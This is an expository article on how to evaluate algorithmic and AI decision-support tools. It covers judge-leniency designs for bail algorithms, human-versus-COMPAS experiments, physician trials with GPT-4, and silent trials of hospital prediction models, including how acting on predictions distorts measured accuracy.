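Agreement is hard to observe when only one expert sees each case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer it from past decisions at a child maltreatment hotline. They train a model to predict whether a call worker would send a case for investigation. They then use influence functions, which estimate how much each past decision affected a prediction, to check whether the model's confident predictions depend on many workers or only one or two. If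 a confident prediction depends on many, they infer that the workers would agree and use the workers' decision as the label. For all other cases, they use the recorded outcome.

This also helps when the recorded outcome is too narrow. The county's risk model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, but call workers are supposed to find children at risk, many of whom can be helped without removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals did not flag. Training on the combined labels significantly improved precision for these cases.

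No recorded outcome can confirm that the workers were right in these cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the data alone can't separate expertise from shared prejudice. They suggest checking whether the inferred labels treat demographic groups differently, which would be a warning sign of prejudice but not proof of it.

Doctors can also guess the missing outcome directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where a decision to withdraw life support hides whether the patient would have recovered. It scores a model against the actual outcome for patients whose outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses for the rest. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible, because a model could do well on the second by reproducing the doctors' pessimism.

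### Where the assumptions can fail

**Random assignment.** New York assigns judges by schedule, not by lottery. If a strict judge often works Saturday nights and Saturday night arrests are more serious, the judge's high jailing rate may reflect the cases. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare judges only within the same court and period, where they found that assignment was as good as random. Such checks can only compare recorded facts about defendants, but if those are balanced across judges, scheduling is unlikely to have unbalanced the unrecorded ones.

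The methods treat all releases as the same, but New York judges can release people on a promise to return, require bail, or send them to a supervised programme. If lenient judges use supervision more often, their defendants may return to court because of the supervision. Part of the difference in failure rates would then come from the conditions of release rather than from who was released.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, one that shifts the decision by chance and affects the outcome only through that decision. Many studies with this design also assume monotonicity: a stricter judge would jail everyone a more lenient judge would jail, plus some others. This assumption may fail because judges may differ in skill as well as leniency.

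*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Each hears 1,000 cases, in which 600 people were negligent and 400 were careful.

| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Found liable overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 59% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 54% |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 51% |

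Judge 1 looks strictest but is the least likely to find a careful person liable. Suppose a finding of liability raises a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20% and has no effect on negligent people. Judge 1 finds 160 fewer careful people liable than judge 3 does, so judge 1's group will have 16 fewer cases of later negligence than judge 3's, despite 80 more findings of liability. A researcher who assumed that the judges differed only in strictness would conclude that every five findings prevent one case of later negligence, when in fact findings never prevent later negligence and sometimes cause it.

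Contraction does not require monotonicity, although the algorithm's results still depend partly on the lenient judge's skill in choosing whom to jail. In their longer working paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) emphasise that their extrapolation doesn't require it either. But differences in judges' skill can still bias the extrapolation. If the judges who release 90% in the earlier example were unusually good at spotting risk, misconduct among the people they released might be 28% instead of 30%. The best-fitting straight line would then give a rate of about 30% at full release, when the true rate is 33%.

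The method needs enough lenient judges, because the part of the line nearest 100% release matters most and often has the fewest judges. The defendants whom even lenient judges jail may also differ from everyone else, for example because they face murder charges. Researchers could then learn little about them from a straight line fitted to judges who release between 60% and 85% of defendants. They can try curves of different shapes, but if these give different estimates at 100%, researchers can't tell from the data which is right.

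### What judges would do with the advice

Even with perfectly random assignment and plenty of lenient judges, these studies estimate what would happen if courts followed the algorithm, whereas a decision aid only advises the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the usual hope that the judge will add private information and correct the algorithm's errors, which requires departing from its advice sometimes. In a randomised trial reported in *Triage Score* (2026), judges who saw a recommendation to release a defendant without bail still set cash bail 46.1% of the time, compared with 52.7% when they didn't see it. If judges ignore the recommendations that would have helped most, courts will achieve little of a simulated 24.7% gain.

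A new policy can also change the behaviour of people it doesn't target. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) considers a quota for prosecutors and has to assume that prosecutors already above it would not change their behaviour. A bail simulation makes a similar assumption about everyone in the system. In 2020, after the data were collected, New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so judges there now choose among different options for a different mix of defendants.

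Random assignment shows bail's average effect, but some arguments about bail concern its effects on individuals. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released freely and ten would miss it if they had to post bail. Bail may have brought ten people to court and harmed nobody, or it may have brought 15 and caused five others to miss court, perhaps because they lost a job over the money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that such questions depend on both potential outcomes for the same person, so no data can answer them without a further assumption, such as that bail never makes anyone less likely to appear.

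To find out how judges use a score, researchers have to randomise whether judges see it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Wisconsin. Their design compares decisions made with and without the advice, whereas a judge-leniency study has only decisions made without it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits them with clarifying and improving on the heuristics that evaluators use when past decisions hide outcomes.

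## Experiments in which people work through old cases

Researchers can also study how people use a tool without running the study in a working court or hospital. They give doctors or lay people descriptions of old cases, with or without the tool's advice, and score the answers against each case's label. These experiments supply the human scores that developers compare their tools with. The results apply to live use only if people judge an old case on paper as they would judge a live one.

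### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Breast screening allows a direct test, because a radiologist can read the same mammogram at work and again in an experiment. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' clinical and experimental decisions about whether to recall women for further tests. In the experiment, the radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others that none of them had read. On average, they performed better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their scores there also varied less between radiologists (P < 0.01).

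If people typically read images less accurately in the laboratory than in practice, comparing an AI tool with laboratory readings of old cases sets the human standard too low. The tool's output for a given image is the same in both settings.

However, the difference may have come from missing information. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own study, ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 examinations they had reported on before. When the readers had the women's earlier mammograms, their decisions agreed fairly well with their original reports (0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves only slightly more (0.77). Without the earlier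 mammograms, agreement with the original reports fell to 0.69.

These readers seemed to find a larger share of cancers in the test than at work, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of cases probably explains part of it. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed, which sets the clinical score at 50%. Readers who normally find more than half of all cancers should score higher than that on a second look, even if nothing else has changed. The five other experts, reading a set built this way, found 70% of the cancers.

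Where people read the cases may matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of standard test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in performance. But everyone in the study knew they were taking a test, so it can't show how reading for a real patient affects performance.

Test sets also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, whereas about 10% of the women in the Australian sets had cancer. Suppose a faint shadow appears in half of women with cancer and in 5% of healthy women. In ordinary screening, a woman with the shadow has about a 7% chance of cancer. In a set where 10% have cancer, the chance is 53%. A sensible reader who notices the difference will recall more women in the experiment, finding more cancers and raising more false alarms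 without reading the images any better.

By the same arithmetic, if an AI tool flagged exactly those shadows, about half of its flags would be right in the experiment, compared with one in 15 at work. Radiologists could reasonably rely on it in the experiment and learn to ignore it in the clinic.

Soh and colleagues found little sign that readers were more willing to recall women during the test. Under Australian standards, clinics should keep recalls to 10% of first screenings and 5% of later ones. The test had no such limit, yet false alarms hardly changed. The results support using test sets to estimate how a group of readers performs. They give weaker support for judging individuals, since agreement was only moderate in six of the 15 comparisons. In a replay with only two physicians, like the Boston emergency study, one unusual reader can easily skew the results.

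### Lay people against a court algorithm

The case mix also determined the result of a well-known comparison between people and COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. They recruited 400 people online, showed each person 50 short descriptions of defendants that listed sex, age, charge and criminal history, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

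Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that their pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. Dressel concluded that the results cast significant doubt on the whole effort of predicting recidivism.

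The pooled figure combines about 20 opinions per defendant, while a judge usually decides alone. Yes-or-no accuracy also doesn't measure how well people judge the size of a risk. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same answers and found that statistical models gave better probabilities than the crowd did.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then changed its conditions. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers counted a probability above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest. Only some participants learned the outcome after each case. The researchers also asked about violent re-arrest, which was much rarer than re-arrest for any offence.

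| Share of correct predictions | Any re-arrest | Violent re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last ten of 50 cases) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The original finding held for any re-arrest, and feedback made little difference. For violent re-arrest, people did worse than COMPAS even with feedback, and far worse without it. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told participants that only 11% of the defendants were re-arrested for a violent offence, but those without feedback were still wrong 40% of the time. Missed re-arrests can account for at most 11 of those 40 percentage points, so at least 29% of their answers wrongly predicted a violent re-arrest.

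COMPAS's score of 89% doesn't demonstrate skill, because always answering "no" would score the same. The gap in this column shows that people overestimated a rare risk. Courts could partly correct for this by telling judges how often their past predictions came true.

A gap in ranking would be harder to fix. Lin and colleagues looked for such a gap using two other groups of offenders, people on probation or under correctional supervision, for whom they could add ten facts, such as details about work, drug use and friends. With only a few facts, participants without feedback ranked offenders about as well as the algorithms did. The extra facts improved the logistic regression's ranking but had little effect on the participants' ranking.

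In the probation group, 9% went back to prison. When participants had the longer descriptions, the half of the group they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% of them when chosen with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, an existing risk score, and 80% when chosen with the researchers' own model.

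People predicted about as well as the algorithms when about half of the defendants reoffended and a few facts contained most of the useful information. They did worse than the algorithms when reoffending was rare, especially without feedback, and when they had more useful information to combine.

The near-even split arose partly because both experiments used ProPublica's file without correcting its follow-up error. Barenstein's correction lowered the share re-arrested to 36.2%, so a sample from the corrected file would probably have been less favourable to the participants.

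In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid defended their use of feedback by arguing that lay people need it to make up for the experience that judges and probation officers gain over years. This is a reasonable objection to using untrained people without feedback as stand-ins for judges, but experience on the bench doesn't supply the same information. Judges may never hear what became of the people they released, and nobody can tell them what the people they jailed would have done if released.

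Neither experiment tested judges or showed participants the algorithm's advice. Both gave people short summaries of relevant facts, whereas real files also contain lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and much that has nothing to do with risk. This extra material could distract a judge or include something useful that the algorithm lacks. The experiments therefore compare ways of using the same short list of facts, which is narrower than testing whether a court should prefer the algorithm.

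### Doctors who can consult a model

Experiments with language models have gone further by giving people the tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to spend an hour on six unpublished cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. Brodeur and colleagues later reprinted the scores on these cases. Median scores were 76% with the model, 74% without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The 95% interval for the difference between the physician groups ran from 4 points worse with the model to 8 points better.

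A replay of the model alone would have produced only the 92% score. But that score came from three runs with a prompt that the researchers had refined in advance, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A model can write such lists in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave some short.

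Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

The effect of AI support may also depend on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

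Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to compare its analysis with the doctor's. One group of doctors saw the model's opinion before forming their own, while the other answered first, then saw the model's opinion and could revise their answers.

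| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, before seeing the model's | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a gap of 3 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

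The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any gain from looking at a case a second time. The comparison between 75% and 85% is better because the doctors who saw the model's opinion first were chosen at random. Even so, doctors who know they can revise may put less effort into a first answer.

Everett and colleagues credit the gains over the 2024 trial to the design of their custom chatbot, because the cases and the scoring were the same. That is plausible, but the doctors' experience with generative AI could also explain the gains, since only 8% were new to it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise doctors between the custom chatbot and an ordinary one.

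In the trial, doctors who changed their minds after seeing the model's opinion improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Researchers can count the model's wrong answers by replaying old cases, but they need an experiment with users to learn how many of those errors people would adopt.

The doctors influenced the model as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answers. In live use, a doctor who asks the model for a second opinion may therefore get their own diagnoses back. An ordinary replay won't reveal this because the model receives only the case.

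An experiment can also vary how the tool presents its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave physicians GPT-4's advice on published image puzzles and varied the format of its explanations. Some of the puzzles may have been in GPT-4's training data. That would distort a comparison with unaided physicians, but it matters much less for a comparison between formats, because the cases are the same in each.

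### Members of the public

Far more of a model's ability can go unused when its users have no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios, from a set of ten, in which they imagined being ill. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, mostly a web search.

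Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models mentioned were correct, compared with about 39% of those in users' final answers.

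Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, which favors answers that name many conditions, and participants named 1.33 on average. The models are also well behind current ones, and a newer model might produce better questions. But a higher score on a medical exam would not show that people using the model would do better. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%.

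Using simulated participants did not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

### What a written case leaves out

In most of these experiments, someone had already gathered the facts, whereas a doctor at work has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Goh and colleagues adapted cases that clinicians had summarised, and they note that this leaves out interviewing the patient and collecting data. A model that does well on a complete summary may do worse when the doctor hasn't yet asked the question that matters. Bean and colleagues tested part of this information gathering by letting users choose what to tell the model, but if the model asked about a symptom missing from the scenario,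 users couldn't answer from experience as a person who was really ill could.

Written cases also lack real stakes. A wrong answer harms nobody, and participants in the British study did not feel the fear or urgency of a real emergency. This might make people more careless than they would be at home or help them think clearly, so researchers can't simply adjust the results in one direction.

Experiments also differ from practice in time pressure. Physicians in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each case and had no other patients to look after. The researchers did not require those assigned to GPT-4 to use it in any set way, but all 22 whose transcripts survived used it. On a busy ward, a doctor might open the tool only for puzzling patients, or not at all, and an experiment that gives everyone the tool can't measure how often that would happen.

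## Running the tool silently on live cases

In a silent trial, a tool runs in a hospital on patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Researchers store each prediction where the staff treating the patient can't see it, then wait for the outcome and compare the two. Unlike doctors in an experiment with written cases, the staff are treating real patients under their usual pressures, and the tool can use only the data the hospital's computers hold at that moment.

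*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical design. Whenever a patient was admitted to the heart services at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted how long they would stay. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later scored them against the actual stays. The test covered all 1,052 admissions over six months.

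This design prevents most of the leaks that affect replays. For the 71-year-old woman from the first section, the tool would store its score at 14:30 on Monday, when her record contained no blood culture order and no billing codes. Her case hadn't ended yet, so its outcome couldn't be in a language model's training data or in web search results. Researchers who include every patient on arrival and wait for all the outcomes also avoid selecting cases by how they turned out.

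In a silent trial, an evaluator still has to check whether each alarm came before the doctor acted, and the labels can be as flawed as in a replay.

Waiting for outcomes also makes silent trials slow. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. However, the tool may predict the earlier outcome better than the one of interest.

### One infection model, two sources of data

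Hospitals often keep a separate research database, which receives tidier records after a delay. A live tool has to use a faster, rougher feed. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much this difference affects a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals.

The model was a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on University of Michigan admissions from 2013 to 2017. It gave every adult inpatient a new risk score each day. The research database received data between a day and a week late, so the team built a live feed with a delay of under eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, they stored the live scores without showing them to staff. Afterwards, they ran the model again on the same patients' data from the research database.

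| Patients and source of data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows use the same source in different years, so the difference between them reflects changes in patients and care. The last two rows cover the same patients, so only the source of the data can explain the difference. Subtracting gives the split:

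AUC loss: 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011 = −0.005 (time) + 0.016 (data source)

Brier loss: 0.189 − 0.163 = 0.026 = 0.023 (time) + 0.003 (data source)

The model's ranking of patients therefore got slightly better with time and slightly worse on the live feed. But only 188 of the 26,864 live stays involved an infection, and the 95% interval for the total AUC loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data can't establish that the live feed harmed the ranking. The retrospective result for ranking held in this silent trial.

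The Brier scores are poor in every row. Infections occurred in 0.7% of stays, so a tool that always predicted zero would score about 0.007. The researchers compared the outcome with each patient's highest score during the stay, which was far too high to serve as a probability. At a threshold fixed in advance, the share of flagged patients who had an infection fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

To find the source of the differences, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research database's version. For the first half of the trial, replacing the patient's past medications raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. No other group added more than 0.005. The two versions of past medications can differ because the live system had to combine two databases to cover the latest weeks, and because the codes that mark an earlier visit as an inpatient stay can change later.

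Some discrepancies were programming errors. For example, the two systems converted hospital location codes differently, which the team could fix by using the same program for both. Others arose because staff keep revising records. Doctors change the planned end date of a drug, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. To reduce this problem, the team switched from drug orders, which doctors often cancel, to records of drugs that nurses had given, which are more stable but arrive later.

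If the live system was garbling data, repairs could close the 0.016 gap between its AUC and the retrospective one. If the research database contained later corrections, the retrospective AUC was too high, and no repair to the live system could match it.

The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Of the 46 stays where the two versions gave very different scores, 41 included many of those days. A replay doesn't show how often a tool will be out of service.

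Developers sometimes have to simplify a model before they can run it live. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports an AUC of 0.874 for a live model that predicted deaths after surgery from 32 inputs, compared with 0.925 for a version with 58 inputs. A hospital that saw only the larger model's AUC would expect too much from the model it could install.

### A kidney model that flagged everyone

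A much larger failure occurred with a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The condition often goes away in infants, but some need surgery, and doctors may repeat scans for years to find out which. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested the model, which predicts from an ultrasound scan whether a child will need surgery.

| Test | AUC | Share of kidneys needing surgery that the model flagged | Share of other kidneys it left alone |
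|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidney scans from 150 children. The model flagged all of them. If doctors had followed its advice, they might have sent about 100 children for invasive tests or surgery they didn't need.

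The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had changed, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The images were the main problem. The original scans were JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the researchers converted the new scans to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

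A replay on the original JPEG files couldn't have revealed this fault. Kwong and colleagues found the repair by trying several changes on the same scans, so the 0.85 isn't an independent test of it. They therefore retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where it had an AUC of 0.91. A version that used only the image scored 0.92, so age and side added nothing measurable.

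The repair restored the model's ranking of cases better than its decisions. In the second trial, the model had a good AUC but still flagged 46% of the children's kidneys that didn't need surgery, compared with 31% in the original test.

The original 0.90 may also have been too high. The researchers treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, so a random split could put one scan in the training set and a very similar one in the test set. Random splits also ignore changes over time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, used discharge notes to predict which patients would return to a New York hospital system within 30 days. Their model had an AUC of 0.841 on notes from the training period and 0.802 on later ones. Developers can therefore see part of the drop in advance by testing on later records, but they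 need a live feed to discover that its files have a different format.

Even the second silent trial used a questionable label. A kidney counted as obstructed if surgeons operated, but Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and changing guidelines. The model could therefore score well by predicting what the hospital's surgeons usually do, whether or not they operate on the right children.

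### A language model that reads clinical notes

A language-model system also scored lower in a recent silent trial than in its retrospective test. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to find side effects of certain cancer drugs in doctors' notes. On 263 old notes, its F1 score was 0.92 for detecting side effects that were active when the doctor wrote the note. Over three months of silent use on 884 new notes, its F1 score was 0.72 for these current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

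The live scores combine three judgements: whether there was a side effect, whether the doctor attributed it to the drug, and whether the doctor stated how certain that was. Combining them probably doesn't explain the drop, because each had an F1 of at least 0.92 for current side effects in the retrospective test. Leaked future outcomes are also unlikely to explain it, because the labels came from people reading the same notes.

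The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of cases. The mix alone could have a large effect. For example, suppose a system finds 90% of side effects and wrongly reports one in 5% of the notes that describe none. If half of the notes describe a side effect, its F1 is 0.92. If only a tenth do, its F1 is 0.77, although its accuracy on each kind of note has not changed. A hospital would still notice the difference, because a third of the system's reports would be wrong, compared with about one in 20 before.

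### What silent trials usually measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles found. The trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians on site found, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The reviewers also found relatively little about how people would use the tools or whether patients and staff had a say in them.

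In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the *Nature Health* review's corresponding author, said that some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful and that others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

Researchers who report only an AUC from a silent trial leave out much of what it can show, such as how many alerts a ward would receive, how long staff would spend on them and how often the system would fail. The Toronto team found that a prediction took under a minute. They also surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace contact with their doctor.

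Four members of that team later joined CANAIRI, an international group developing guidance for silent trials, which have no formal guidelines yet. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), the group proposes using silent trials to choose alert thresholds, check data security and fit the tool into the hospital's routines. It also wants researchers to test whether the tool works equally well for different groups of local patients, and to involve patients in the evaluation.

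Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, would eventually like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. The kidney model is a good argument for this, because a difference in file format may affect one hospital and not another. But Kwong and colleagues note that a silent trial needs enough patients, AI expertise and close cooperation between clinicians and researchers, which small hospitals may lack. If hospitals could meet the requirement by reporting an AUC, it would also miss many of the problems CANAIRI is meant to find.

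### When a good prediction looks wrong

Once staff can see a tool's output, they may change the outcomes that evaluators later use to score it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. A tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. If doctors can see the alerts, they treat all 200.

| | Alerts hidden | Treatment prevents half the flagged cases | Treatment prevents all the flagged cases |
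|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 200 flagged | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Sepsis among the other 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of sepsis cases the tool flagged | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The tool flags the same patients in every column. In the last column, it has helped prevent 80 cases of sepsis, but its AUC is worse than guessing. Predictions are called self-defeating when acting on them prevents the outcome they predicted.

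Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed the effect by altering the data used to evaluate a published hospital model. They marked some flagged patients as treated and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's predictions hadn't changed. In a further simulation, the tool raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. In relative terms, the measured share of bad outcomes that it flagged was then off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a tool that was helping patients.

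Developers could also use this effect as an excuse for a bad tool. Epic's fact sheet for its first sepsis model listed AUCs of 0.76 or higher, but Michigan researchers measured 0.63. In the example above, treatment would have to prevent about two-thirds of the flagged cases to lower the AUC by 0.13, the smallest gap between those figures. Early treatment would have to be remarkably effective to explain such a gap by itself.

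### When a harmful prediction looks right

A prediction can also make itself come true, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the hospital doesn't treat them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so not treating these patients makes the predicted early deaths more likely.

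Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned survival rates of 60% and 40%, and its AUC was 0.60. Now the hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more of them die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

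The AUC would also rise, but with a benefit to patients, if the hospital had previously treated nobody and the treatment helped those with the better predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in simple cases an evaluator can use the change in AUC to tell benefit from harm if they also know whom the hospital treated before and whether the predicted event is good or bad. Their rule assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but real hospitals rarely have such uniform policies.

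Checking calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as predicted, helps more but also needs interpretation, because the same error can appear whether patients benefited or were harmed. When treatment prevents half of the flagged sepsis cases, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% develop sepsis, and the patients as a group have benefited. In the radiotherapy example, 20% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive, and the patients as a group were harmed.

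Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treated patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference to that outcome. Such a model can still help with treatment decisions, so the paper's conclusion that it is useless for them goes slightly too far. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

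A tool's calibration can worsen even when the tool has not changed anyone's care. The Michigan infection model's Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years, on data from the same source, although no doctor or nurse ever saw its predictions.

### Monitoring a tool that people act on

One solution is to keep part of the silent trial going by hiding the tool's output for a random sample of patients. Their outcomes show how well the tool predicts when nobody acts on its output. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on the tool, because patients in the sample may receive worse care.

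Adding treatment as an input can make a model's predictions worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients most often, so the model may learn to associate treatment with bad outcomes. It would then raise a patient's predicted risk just after a doctor had given treatment to lower the actual risk.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the tool prevented and add them back. Let D be the bad outcome, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the tool caused. The share of alerts that would have been correct without any response to them is

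P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the sepsis example with half the flagged cases prevented, the overall rate fell from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. Alerts went to 20% of patients, and 20% of those patients developed sepsis. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.40, the same as when the alerts were hidden.

In practice, nobody observes the 10%, so the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works. If it thinks treatment prevented 20 cases instead of 40, the formula gives 30% instead of 40%. The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in the researchers' simulations, but real records may omit why doctors treated some patients and not others. The method also assumes the tool affects care only through its alerts. If doctors are less watchful when there is no alert, patients the tool failed to flag may get worse care, and the formula won't account for that.

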